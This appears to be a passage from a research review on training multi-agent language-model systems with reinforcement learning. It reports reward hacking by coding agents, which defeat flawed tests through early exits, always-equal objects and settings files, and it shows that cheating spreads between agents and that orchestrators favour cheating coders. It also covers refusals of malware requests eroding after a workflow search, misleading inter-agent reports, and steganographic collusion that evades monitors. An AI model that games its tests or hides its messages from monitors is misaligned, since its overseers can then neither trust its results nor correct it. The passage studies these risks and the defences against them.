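Training the main agent alone raised the speed-up, but the system answered fewer questions correctly and its critical path got longer. Speed-up here is the ratio of total work to critical path length, and it rose because total work grew faster than the critical path. The reward covered only correctness, so this wasn't reward hacking. But a developer who had rewarded speed-up might have mistaken the increase for progress.

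Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Of five models that Wu and colleagues ran as swarms, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest accuracy, 75.3%, and the lowest speed-up, 1.39. Their full training procedure raised another model's accuracy from 58.0% to 73.5%, but its speed-up barely changed, from 1.69 to 1.71.

Running more agents at once doesn't reliably save more time either. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as prompted orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, including diagnosing faults, downloading files and writing long surveys. The orchestrators had to delegate because they could not use tools or answer the problems themselves. The researchers recorded the average number of sub-agents running at once, and how much longer the same work would have taken if done one piece at a time.

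Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues conclude that the savings depend on avoiding needless waiting and repeated work. Their measure may overstate the time saved by wasteful swarms, because a redundant sub-agent adds to the time the work would have taken in sequence.

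The experiment can't show that this result came from Moonshot's training, which rewarded K2.5 for starting sub-agents. Qwen3.5-397B also ran unusually many sub-agents at once, and K2.5 was working in an unfamiliar framework with other companies' models as its sub-agents. K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten for average accuracy, although it was the best open model at two of the three tasks designed to test delegation.

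### Other rewards and their exploits

Any other measure of good coordination can go wrong in a similar way. The table separates what researchers have observed from conjectures based on how the reward works.

| What earns the reward | Behaviour that exploits it | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting sub-agents | Starting many without dividing the task | Bonus for finished subtasks, and both bonuses fade | Moonshot describes it but gives no rate |
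| Calling a preferred tool | Calling it when there is no need | No reward for failed attempts, and a charge for cost | Conjecture |
| Influencing the next message | Padding messages | A judge that looks for evidence | Conjecture |
| Finishing subtasks | Creating trivially easy ones | The bonus fades, or a judge asks whether the result helped | Conjecture |
| Pleasing a model judge | Writing what the judge overrates | A separate judge, known answers and several sets of criteria | Seen in training single models |

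**Useless tool calls.** ToolOrchestra's reward includes the number of calls to tools the user prefers. Suppose two attempts both solve a task, but one calls the preferred search engine once and the other calls it three times. After the counts are rescaled within this group of attempts, the first gets 0 for this term and the second gets 1, even if the two extra searches found nothing new. The reward also includes a penalty for cost, which discourages extra calls unless the user sets its weight to zero.

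Agents can also make useless calls even when no reward encourages those calls. When Wu and colleagues trained all the agents with shared credit and rewarded only correct answers, the critical paths in validation runs grew much longer while accuracy barely rose. An increase in tool calls therefore does not prove that a system is exploiting a bonus.

**Padded messages.** One remedy for lazy agents gives credit to messages that influence the next one, but a long or insistent message could have a large influence without containing anything useful. The judge in LEAD-RL is stricter. It counts generic or duplicated research as neutral, along with reports that state the correct answer without supporting evidence. It also reads no more than 6,000 characters of each report, which limits what padding could achieve.

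A more obvious remedy is to penalize agents for length, but this can make them worse at using longer outputs. Moonshot found that single models trained under a rigid length budget often kept cutting their reasoning short and couldn't make good use of more space later. It therefore alternated between training with a budget, applied only to problems the model already solved often enough, and training without one. When Moonshot tried this on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, output length fell by 25–30% with little effect on scores.

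The model also repeated its checks much less often. Moonshot regards those checks as redundant, and the stable scores suggest that most of them were. A similar penalty would be riskier for the web shop's checker, because its repeated checks matter most for rare faults that the tests may not cover.

**Trivial subtasks.** Moonshot's finish bonus depends on whether sub-agents complete their assignments, so the safest way to earn it is to assign subtasks that nobody could fail. Liu and colleagues' reward for well-formed plans has a similar weakness, since a short plan with undemanding steps would earn it more easily than an ambitious one. But an easy plan that leads to a wrong answer still loses out on their performance reward.

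LEAD-RL avoids the problem by judging a sub-agent's report on whether it helps answer the original question, rather than on whether the sub-agent completed its assignment. It also gives no bonus for a good report, so a sub-agent that fools the judge can escape blame for a failure but can't earn extra reward.

A judge's standards can shift if it shares weights with the agents it scores. Suppose the web shop uses one model for every role and adds a reward for the checker's approval. Each update that improves the coders also changes the checker, and training may increase approval most easily by making the checker more lenient. LEAD-RL also uses the model in training to review reports and final answers, but approval earns no reward, so leniency is not directly rewarded.

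The separate judge whose labels do affect training, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is fixed, and the agents never see its verdicts. It can still become less reliable as the agents learn to write reports unlike any that people have checked it on. The same model also decides whether final answers are correct, in training and in the later tests, so a consistent mistake would raise both the reward and the reported accuracy. This risk is small for BrowseComp, where most answers are short facts, but serious for essays or designs.

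Moonshot tries to prevent gaming by using several sets of grading criteria, chosen to suit the kind of task, so that the model doesn't learn to satisfy just one. The model should then gain less from exploiting a blind spot in any one set. This wouldn't help much against a weakness that all the judges share, such as a bias towards confident writing.

### Would removing the bonuses be enough?

A developer could avoid all these exploits by rewarding only the final result. LEAD-RL does this, and its agents still learned to do more work in parallel. It didn't face serial collapse because its starting model had already learned to delegate from examples, so training had plenty of delegated attempts to compare. Gao and colleagues improved their prompted orchestrators without training by adding lessons from earlier runs, such as useful tricks and notes on each model, to the orchestrator's prompt.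 If a model can already delegate reasonably well, there is little reason to add a bonus for coordination.

Waste can grow even without a bonus, as it did when Wu and colleagues trained agents with shared credit. A reward for correctness alone is the same whether the agents take 100 steps or 400.

The same applies to Moonshot's orchestrator once the weights reach zero. If it has learned to start idle sub-agents, doing so doesn't lower the task reward as long as the answer is right, and it adds no critical steps if those sub-agents finish before the others. Only a penalty on total work would clearly discourage this. Liu and colleagues include one, and without it their sub-agents wrote much more. Moonshot also rewards short outputs, which would work as such a penalty if the reward counted the sub-agents' text as well as the orchestrator's.

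Agents can also exploit the task reward, which remains after the bonuses are removed. For open-ended work, K2.5's task reward comes from model judges, which have the weaknesses already described. In the web shop, the reward comes from tests that don't cover every kind of order, and starting more agents can make such gaps easier to exploit.

Suppose a bug is too hard for any of the coders to repair properly, but each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong repair that passes both the shop's own tests and the hidden ones. If the orchestrator starts 50 coders and submits any repair that passes the shop's tests, the chance that at least one produces such a wrong repair is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Coders that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower. But training would still reinforce starting many coders, because doing so raises the task reward.

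## How optimising the score can favour cheating and unsafe behaviour

An orchestrator can be rewarded for its sub-agents' cheating even if it never cheats itself. Suppose coder A in the web shop repairs 50% of bugs, and the hidden tests pass exactly those repairs. Coder B repairs 10%, but it has learned to make the tests pass without fixing the bug, so it passes on 90% of bugs. A router that learns from test passes will send every bug to coder B. Compared with sending every bug to coder A, this raises the measured success rate from 50% to 90% but lowers the true rate from 50% to 10%.

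The router has learned which coder scores best, as its developers wanted, without needing any intent to cheat. The company also loses information about which repairs are wrong. When coder A did all the work, half the repairs failed the tests and everyone knew which ones. With coder B, 80% of bugs get a wrong repair that counts as a pass.

A router that could recognise hard bugs would do less harm. Suppose half the bugs are easy, and coder A fixes all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, while coder B fixes the same share of each. The router would then score highest by sending the easy bugs to A and the hard ones to B.

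| Routing | Passes | True repairs | Wrong repairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to coder A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everything to coder B | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Easy bugs to A, hard bugs to B | 95% | 55% | 40% |

The split beats coder A alone even on true repairs, but 40% of bugs now get a wrong repair that looks right. Many of the routers described earlier were poor at telling easy requests from hard ones, so a real router's results might well be closer to those in the second row.

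Spot checks can reverse the preference only if they are frequent or carry a penalty. Suppose the company uses a reliable method to re-test a random share a of the passes, and gives a reward of 0 to any repair it finds to be a cheat. Coder B's average reward is then 0.9 − 0.8a, which drops below coder A's 0.5 only if the company re-tests more than half of the passes. If the reward for a detected cheat is −4 instead, coder B's average is 0.9 − 4a, and re-testing just over 10% of the passes is enough.

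### Coders that learned to fool their tests

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Duke University, trained coders like coder B and put them in teams with clean ones. They started with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and first trained them on about 47,000 invented documents about automatic tests and how a program can defeat them. The documents stood in for technical pages that a model might read in ordinary training, and they presented the tricks as misaligned behaviour.

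After ordinary instruction training, the researchers ran 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems. Most of the reward came from passing a flawed test program, and the rest came from formatting the response correctly. The prompts did not mention cheating.

The test program ran the submitted code and loaded any files that came with it, so a submission could interfere with its own test. It could end the test early with a success signal, return an object that compares as equal to every answer, or add a settings file that made the report show failures as passes. The researchers also wrote a strict evaluator that ran the solution separately and compared its answers with the correct ones. They used it only to audit the results, not as a reward.

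A submission counted as a confirmed cheat if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the flawed test and failed the strict one. The researchers inspected 400 such submissions by hand and agreed with the label every time. The confirmed figures understate how much cheating there was, because some models also wrote the expected answers straight into their code, which this definition doesn't count.

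All four models learned to cheat. For the team experiments, the researchers chose a Qwen model that mostly used the settings file and a Gemma model that mostly ended the test early. Versions given only the documents or only the reinforcement learning led other agents to cheat in no more than about 2% of submissions. A coder's cheating can also spread without training on a flawed reward. When the researchers instructed a clean Gemma model to cheat and encourage others to cheat, its cheating spread about as much as the trained model's. The same approach had little effect with the Qwen model, which rarely produced a working cheat from instructions alone.

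In a separate set of runs, the prompt described the tricks, and the documents were left out. Even when the prompt forbade the tricks, the models learned to cheat, though later and somewhat less often.

Models without this preparation cheat less often, but some still do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, each working alone, on multi-step tasks with a tempting shortcut. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model from the opening section that was trained on results alone. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but then learned mainly from examples. This comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the two models differ in everything that came after the initial training.

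These rates are far below coder B's. A router could still magnify them, because it favours whichever agent scores higher, even if the difference comes from a few exploits.

### Do orchestrators give the cheating coder more work?

Hu and colleagues tested this with an orchestrator that assigned each problem to one of four coders. One coder cheated, and the other three (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) were clean. The orchestrator saw each coder only as a numbered agent with its past submissions, its pass rate on the flawed test, and a made-up size and price. As a control, the researchers replaced the cheating coder with a clean version of the same model and kept its number, size and price.

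The researchers prompted these orchestrators rather than training them. Each was an existing model instructed to get as many tasks as possible solved correctly at a reasonable cost. It learned how well the coders performed only from the growing record in its context.

Several of the models, but not all, gave the cheating coder more work than its clean version. Price can't fully explain this, because several still did so when the researchers removed all sizes and prices and asked only for correct solutions. However, the problems were hard enough that the clean version probably passed few of them. The experiment therefore shows that some orchestrators give a coder more work for passing, even when it passes by cheating. It doesn't show that they would choose a cheating coder over an honest one with the same pass rate.

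The orchestrators could also read the cheating code, a chance to notice the cheating that a router trained on pass rates alone wouldn't have had. Training an orchestrator on the flawed score should strengthen the preference for the cheating coder, since every pass by that coder would raise the orchestrator's own reward. This prediction is based on how the training works, and the experiment didn't test it.

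Some systems combine answers from several coders instead of choosing one coder in advance. Hu and colleagues gave a clean model the submissions of one cheating coder and three clean ones, along with their results on the flawed test, and asked it for the team's final answer. When at least one clean submission also passed, fewer than 1% of the final answers were confirmed cheats. When only the cheating submission passed, most models still avoided it, but Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheat in 23% of cases with the Qwen coder and 43% with the Gemma coder. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 35% and 13% of cases, respectively. The danger was therefore greatest on problems that no clean coder had solved, where a developer would most want a passing answer.

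### How cheating spreads between agents

A cheating coder that gets more work also produces more of the code that other agents read. To test the effect of this, Hu and colleagues exposed 14 clean models to the cheating coders in three ways. In the first and simplest test, a clean coder saw three, five or ten of the cheating coder's passing submissions to other problems, then wrote one solution. In the second, both coders worked through 12 rounds of problems and stored their submissions and results in a shared memory. In the third, the cheating coder acted as a planner and wrote instructions in plain English for a clean coder.

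The table shows how often some of the clean models produced a confirmed cheat when working with the Qwen coder.

| Clean model | Ten code examples | Shared memory | One plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.4% | 10.2% |
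| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | not tested |

The differences are large and don't follow general ability. Hu and colleagues point out that a model must be both able and willing to use a trick, so a low rate can mean that it is well behaved or that it didn't understand what it saw. Llama 3.3 fits the second explanation, because it never copied the trick from code but often used it when a plan spelled it out. Nearly all of the Qwen coder's cheating plans were explicit about their purpose.

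The rate also depended on the trick. With ten examples from the Gemma coder, which ended the test early, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 18.6% instead of 84.9%. The researchers suggest that a settings file looks like ordinary test equipment, while a bare command to quit looks unrelated to the problem. Their instructions may also have favoured the settings file, because the clean coder was told that the test program would load any extra files it created.

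Testing a model on a single attempt can also make it look safer than it is. In another experiment, a coder whose first solution failed could read the error messages and try again for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5, which had almost never copied the trick, cheated in 14.5% of these cases after seeing three of the Qwen coder's examples and in 24.9% after seeing ten. Letting the planner revise its plan after failed tests had a similar effect on some models. Llama 3.3's cheating rate, for example, rose from 16.0% to 40.9%.

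Finally, the researchers removed the cheating coder after the first step and passed code through a chain of six clean coders, all running on the same model. Each coder saw only passing submissions from the one before. On the full set of problems, correct solutions usually replaced the cheats. But on problems that a model could solve by itself no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and it grew in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chain that started from the Gemma coder.

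Later coders put the command to quit inside otherwise normal programs and added comments justifying it. A judge model rated these justifications as increasingly persuasive. The last coder's submissions spread much better than the original ones. Ten of them led Qwen3-235B to cheat 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for ten from the Gemma coder.

The flawed test determined which submissions the next coder would see. This was enough for a more convincing version of the trick to emerge, even though nobody trained these agents to persuade each other and their weights never changed.

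### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a few cheats in a chain should multiply. Their propagation factor is

R = kθ / u₀

Here k is the number of examples each coder sees, θ is the probability that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheating example, and u₀ is the probability that it passes the flawed test after seeing none. A small share of cheats grows from one coder to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

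Suppose 1% of the passing submissions are cheats and each coder sees five examples. About 5% of attempts will then include a cheating example, and if θ is 0.15, about 0.75% of attempts become new cheats. If coders pass half the time without cheating (u₀ = 0.5), the new cheats make up about 0.75 / 50, or 1.5%, of the submissions that the next coder can see. The share has grown by half, which matches R = 5 × 0.15 / 0.5 = 1.5. If coders pass 90% of the time without cheating, the same number of cheats is spread among more good submissions, so R is 0.75 / 0.9, or about 0.83, and the cheating dies out.

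A willingness to copy that may be harmless on easy tasks can spread on hard ones. This matters because developers often train systems on hard problems.

The formula assumes that each coder draws its examples at random and independently from the previous coder's passing submissions. It also assumes that the chance of cheating depends only on how many of those examples are cheats, that a coder shown no cheats never cheats, and that these probabilities stay the same along the chain. The result holds only while cheats are rare, so cheating can grow even with R below 1 if it starts out common.

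Some of these assumptions fail in practice, since the justifications in the Gemini chain made later coders more willing to copy. Reinforcement learning on the flawed score would also violate them, because it would reward each agent for copying and so raise θ.

Even so, the formula did well in two tests. The researchers estimated R for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheating example came with a justification, and below 1 when it didn't. These chains grew as justifications became common, while the chains with estimates below 1 both with and without a justification shrank.

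They then mixed correct solutions into the pool of candidates at each step. According to the formula, cheating would stop growing once correct solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew when there were no correct solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. They ran only three chains for each mixture, but this is better evidence than the first comparison because they changed one of the quantities and saw the predicted effect.

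### Reviewing the code before delivery

The simplest remedy Hu and colleagues tried was self-review. Before each submission, they prompted the coder to check whether its code solved the problem or only exploited the grader, and to rewrite it if necessary. The prompt didn't mention any particular trick. Self-review reduced cheating in every model they tested, but most still produced some confirmed cheats.

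A separate verifier did better, blocking most cheats when the researchers used it as a final gate to accept or reject submissions. However, most verifiers let more cheats through when their input stated that the submission had passed all its tests. The web shop's checker would normally receive this information, so the developer might do better to withhold it.

The researchers also sent the verifier's objections back to the planner and coder to try again. Every verifier reduced the share of problems that ended with a delivered cheat, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But even those verifiers rejected some genuine solutions, which the researchers identified by reading the submissions. They tested both remedies only with the Qwen coder as planner, so the results may not carry over to cheating that spreads through code or shared memory.

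Rejecting good work costs more than the lost solutions. If a verifier checks submissions before other agents see them, the propagation factor becomes

R × (share of cheats accepted / share of other passing submissions accepted)

If R is 1.5, a verifier that accepts 20% of cheats and 80% of honest submissions lowers the factor to 0.375. A stricter verifier that still accepts 20% of cheats but only 25% of honest submissions removes most of the honest examples that would have diluted the cheats. The factor then falls only to 1.2, so cheating keeps growing.

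Developers can address the problem earlier by repairing the test. In the single-model experiments, Thaman made the environment harder to exploit, for example by removing access to the grader's files. This cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing the number of tasks solved. Such repairs work only against flaws the developer can anticipate, so this approach complements a verifier but doesn't replace it. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues recommend checking final submissions with an evaluator that doesn't share the weaknesses of the one used in training.

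### A workflow search that reduced refusals

Optimising a score can make a system less safe even when the score has no flaw to exploit. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with AFlow, the workflow search described earlier. They used it to improve a workflow for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct running every step. The search ran for 20 rounds, starting from a single step that wrote an answer. In the best workflow it found, the model wrote three answers independently and a final step chose among them. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

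The researchers then gave both the original and the final workflow 160 requests for malicious software. Refusals fell from 58 (36.3%) to 9 (5.6%). The rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although a person reading the new workflow would have seen nothing alarming in it.

HumanEval contains no malicious requests, so the search did not reward keeping refusals. Shao and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to the step that chooses among the answers. In one example, this step chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message claiming to do so. Choosing the more complete answer helps with ordinary programming but is harmful when the request is malicious.

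A simple calculation fits this explanation. If each of the three answers had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always chose code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three answers were refusals. This would happen for 4.8% of requests (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%.

But the answers were probably not independent. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers similar, and a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. In that case more refusals should have survived, so something else may have contributed, such as changes the search made to the prompts. When the researchers told the final step to avoid unsafe answers, refusals recovered only to 13.1% and successful attacks fell only to 77.5%, so either that instruction was too weak or the final step was not the whole cause.

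The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used one model and one search. In a related experiment on memory, the researchers reported a starting refusal rate of 46.3% for the same model on the same benchmark, ten points higher than in this one. The drop of about 31 points is still much larger than that discrepancy. The experiment also did not test a three-answer workflow written by a person for comparison. Such a workflow might reduce refusals just as much, in which case the only problem with the search would be that it adopted the workflow without testing its safety.

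This was a workflow search, not reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from it how often a trained orchestrator would develop the same problem. But an orchestrator rewarded only for working code could also learn to ask several coders and submit whichever answer isn't a refusal.

### Similar losses in single agents

Shao and colleagues found the same pattern in single models that did learn by reinforcement. They tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents its own coding tasks and earns reward for solving them. On the same 160 malicious requests, the refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6% for a coding model with 7 billion parameters and from 32.5% to 5.0% for one with 14 billion. The researchers found nothing explicitly harmful in the tasks the smaller model invented.

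Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the decline in safety. When the researchers instead trained the smaller model to imitate its own correct solutions, it became less safe than the version trained by reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, the original model responded safely 70.5% of the time, the version trained by reinforcement learning 63.5% and the version trained by imitation 52.3%. Training only for skill at one kind of task seems able to make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whichever method the developer uses.

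An agent can also start behaving badly because of a record of its past scores, without any training. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent stored each customer's request, its own response and the rating it received. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began giving refunds to people who hadn't asked for them.

The researchers repeated this with seven leading models in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, using histories they had written to make a harmful shortcut appear successful. The models took inappropriate actions in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no history. Telling them to treat the history as reference material and decide for themselves reduced the rate to 51.4%. The orchestrators that chose among four coders were in a similar position in the test without sizes and prices, because they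 could judge the coders only by their past work and its scores.

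## Whether training makes messages between agents unreadable

A developer who suspects a coder of cheating would probably start by reading the agents' messages to each other. That helps only if the messages mean what they seem to mean. This is usually a safe assumption when people have designed the message forms, but it is less safe when agents learn their wording from the score, because the score doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the conversation.

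### Why a private code could win

Suppose the web shop's orchestrator tells coder B to "correct the price function". Training reinforces this sentence based only on the result, so the sentence becomes more likely if coder B makes the right change and the hidden tests pass. But the tests would also pass if the orchestrator wrote "correct the page" and coder B had learned to respond by editing the price function.

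If the sender and the receiver swap the meanings of their messages in the same way, their actions and reward stay the same. Three instructions can be matched to three jobs in six ways (3 × 2 × 1), and all six earn the same task reward, including the one that uses the instructions' plain English meanings.

Other pressures can then push agents towards a code. If agents lose reward for every token they write, shorter messages are better as long as the receiver still understands them. If a grader penalises agents for saying certain things openly, messages that convey those things indirectly score higher. Agents earn nothing for keeping their messages understandable to people unless the developer adds a reward for it.

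This shows that training could tolerate a code, but not that it would find one. Suppose there are two faults and two instructions. The orchestrator uses the instructions in their plain sense with probability x and swaps them otherwise. Coder B reads them in their plain sense with probability y and swaps them otherwise. The right repair happens when both use the plain sense or both swap:

success = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

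If x and y are both 0.9, success is 0.82. Raising x to 0.95 increases success to 0.86, and lowering it to 0.85 reduces success to 0.78. The reward therefore pushes the orchestrator towards plain English because coder B already understands it.

The result changes if coder B usually misinterprets instructions. Suppose y is 0.4 and coder B's weights are frozen. Plain instructions then succeed 40% of the time and swapped ones 60%, so the orchestrator learns to send the opposite of what the task requires, which anyone reading the trace would take for an error.

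*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) also models learning between an instructor and an executor as a system that changes over time, and identifies which policies, within a class of simple ones, will drift from plain meanings. In the example above, the outcome depends entirely on where the agents start. Modern language models can already interpret each other's English fairly well at the start, so there is reason to expect less drift than in older experiments with weaker models.

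### What keeps the language in place

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model writes during training. A model trained on human text will almost never invent a cipher by chance, and the receiver wouldn't understand it. Training can much more easily lead to shorter English, because the model already writes some terse messages and the receiver can read them.

Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single message it amounts to

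penalty = β × ln(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the model being trained produces the message, p₀ is the probability that the original model produces it in the same situation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.01 and the orchestrator sends a coded message almost every time, while the original model would have sent it once in 5,000 attempts. The penalty is about 0.085, so the code increases the net reward only if it raises the success rate by more than 8.5 percentage points. For a terse English phrase that the original model would have used once in 50 attempts, the penalty is only about 0.039.

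A KL penalty discourages codes but doesn't rule them out. Developers sometimes reward fluent text for the same purpose, but "Correct the page" is fluent English even when the fault is in the price function, so a fluency reward would not discourage an agent from writing it. A KL penalty would discourage this, because the original model, having read the bug report, would rarely name the wrong part of the program.

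Fixing the receiver's weights makes it harder for agents to develop a code of their own, because only the sender can adapt. This helps most when the receiver understands plain language well. If the receiver responds better to odd wording, the sender can still learn to use it, as in the example with coder B.

Training is also less likely to make messages unreadable when they go to a mix of models. The Conductor writes instructions for models from several companies, and a phrase that works only on GPT-5 would be a poor choice when the same instruction might go to Gemini or Claude. The risk is greater when one set of weights plays every role, because each update then changes both the sender and the receiver.

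Training on varied tasks can also help. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* reports that an instructor and an executor trained together on many tasks improve with less drift. One likely reason is that a private meaning that works for one task tends to cause mistakes in others. For example, if the agents use "the page" to mean the price function, the orchestrator needs another way to ask for a change to the actual page.

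### Shorter and stranger language

Researchers saw language drift well before agents ran on today's large models. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) connected two translation systems, one translating into English and the other out of it. When training rewards only the final translation, the English in the middle can become anything the second system can use. The researchers also rewarded fluent English. The remedy in the paper's title, tying the words to images, complements this because a fluent sentence can still be about the wrong thing.

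*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) further trained a picture-captioning model on a reward for successful communication. Without a KL penalty, the model stopped producing grammatical sentences. With the penalty, it wrote sentences such as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical, but the researchers marked "on" as wrong for that picture. They measured the loss of grammar by each message's probability under a separate language model, which would not detect the mistake about the tent.

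Those models were far weaker than current ones, so Jha and colleagues' experiments are a better guide. In their number-sharing task with a shared reward, the average message first grew from 56 to 74 characters during training, as agents added a request for the others' numbers. It then shrank to 41 characters. The five most common templates covered 29% of messages at the start of training and 95% at the end.

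The final messages were still easy to read. A typical one was "My private number is forty-two." The share of messages in which the sender gave its own number rose from 71% to 90%, and the share in which it only asked for another agent's number fell from 21% to 3%. Training had removed variety and small talk, and a person checking these messages would probably find them clearer than the early ones.

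The token penalty can directly explain only a little of the shortening. Cutting 33 characters saves roughly eight tokens per message, or about 32 for a team of four, out of an allowance of more than 30,000. This raises the reward by about 0.0002. GRPO can magnify such differences when every team in a group succeeds, but most of the variation in the penalty would then come from the agents' private reasoning, which is much longer. Asking for other agents' numbers had also become pointless once everyone was sending them unasked, and late in training, longer messages were associated with slightly lower success.

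The messages also kept traces of the prompt. The prompt's example message contained the sentence "Please share your own assignment", which still appeared in 23% of late messages. The example used the number 42, and when agents misstated their own number, they gave 42 in a quarter of cases, while the next most common wrong value accounted for 4%. Agents seem to have kept parts of a human-written example even where these didn't help them, which fits the view that starting habits are hard to lose.

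This training included a KL penalty, so it can't show how the language would have changed without one. The listed settings for the exit-finding task include no such penalty. In that task, the agents first learned from scripted demonstrations with two message templates, one for claiming a branch and one for reporting it empty, and they kept using both throughout 200 updates. Teams that skipped the demonstrations wrote freer messages, which shortened from 97 to 74 characters but remained in English.

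These results are encouraging, since all four agents shared weights and could have developed a code together. However, the tasks needed only simple messages, the models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and 200 updates may be too few for a code to develop. Repeating the training runs would be affordable. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a post on training small agents to work together, includes a communication-training example that takes about five hours on two H200 processors and costs roughly $50.

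### Messages whose plain meaning is misleading

A readable message can still mislead a person about what the agents are doing. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on learned communication, distinguishes three kinds of drift. Structural drift makes messages less grammatical, and semantic drift changes what words mean. In pragmatic drift, the sender and receiver adapt to each other until a person would interpret a message differently than the sender expects the receiver to.

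In the web shop, "looks fine" from the checker might come to mean "I ran the tests and they passed", while "approved" means "I didn't look". The coders would learn to respond differently to the two phrases, but a manager would read both as approval. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* shows a real example from a jointly trained instructor and executor, in which the executor's action didn't match the ordinary meaning of the message. The pair could still succeed, because success depended on the action.

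In a more recent example, agents in Jha and colleagues' exit-finding teams sent misleading messages. An agent that had visited every room in a branch never wrongly reported that it had no exit. But when the sender had seen at most half of the branch, 13% of such reports were false, and 65% of those false reports also claimed that the sender had checked every onward door.

These reports made teams fail more often. When an agent read a false report about the branch with the exit, its team succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. Some of that gap may reflect harder searches, which leave more time for mistakes.

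The false claim probably came from the demonstrations rather than from any plan to deceive. The scripted explorers ended their reports by saying they had checked every onward door, which was true because the script had done so. The models learned to include that sentence in their reports, and then used it whether or not they had checked. Reinforcement learning hardly corrected this. On the same search trees, the share of teams in which someone read a false report fell by 2.2 percentage points between early and late training, with a standard error of 1.9.

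Whether a message is readable is separate from how much it influences its receiver, which can be hard to measure even when the message is clear. Agents explored far fewer of the same rooms when they could tell each other which doors they were claiming, so the messages helped. But after reading a teammate's claim to a door at the same fork, agents chose a different door only 58% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if they chose among the three doors at random. Random choice is the wrong comparison because agents that couldn't communicate tended to choose the first door on the list.

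An agent's private reasoning may not explain its messages either. In the number-sharing task with individual rewards, agents that stayed silent were more likely to be right than agents that sent messages, so sharing didn't help an agent earn reward. But near the end of training, the agents that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in their reasoning in only 1% of turns, and they planned to send their number in 47%.

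Whether an agent ever sent a message depended partly on timing. If a teammate's message interrupted an agent before it had sent anything, the agent usually turned to its inbox and often never returned to its plan. Of the agents interrupted on their first turn, 54% never sent a message, compared with 16% of the rest. Training had reinforced a habit that earned more reward, but no agent had to decide to withhold anything, and the traces contained almost no evidence of selfish intentions.

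### Hidden content in ordinary text

Steganography is hiding a message inside content that looks innocent. If an agent can choose among eight equally natural ways to phrase a report, its choice can carry three bits of information that the words don't state. A receiver that knows how to interpret the choice can recover those bits, but a human reader misses them. Each report looks normal by itself, so to detect this, a monitor may have to find a statistical pattern across many messages.

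Agents need stronger pressure to hide content in their messages than to shorten their language. Two coders can exchange a fact by writing it down, and hiding it reduces their accuracy for no gain. They have an incentive to hide it when stating it openly is penalised but knowing it still raises the score. In the web shop, for example, the company might forbid the agents to pass on customers' personal details, even though the checker could do its job better with them.

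*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad survey of safety problems, summarises work by Motwani and colleagues on language-model agents that collude in this way. They found that hidden communication could arise without explicit reward, and even when the agents had instructions not to do it. They explain that if covert communication helps the agents do better at the task, optimising a badly specified objective may be enough to produce it, without any intention to deceive.

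Mathew and colleagues reported a similar result in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024). Reinforcement learning that changed a model's weights and repeated feedback in a model's prompt could each produce hidden messages, some of which survived both monitoring and paraphrasing. The researchers set out to elicit this behaviour, so their experiments show that it is possible but not how often it would arise in an ordinary agent team.

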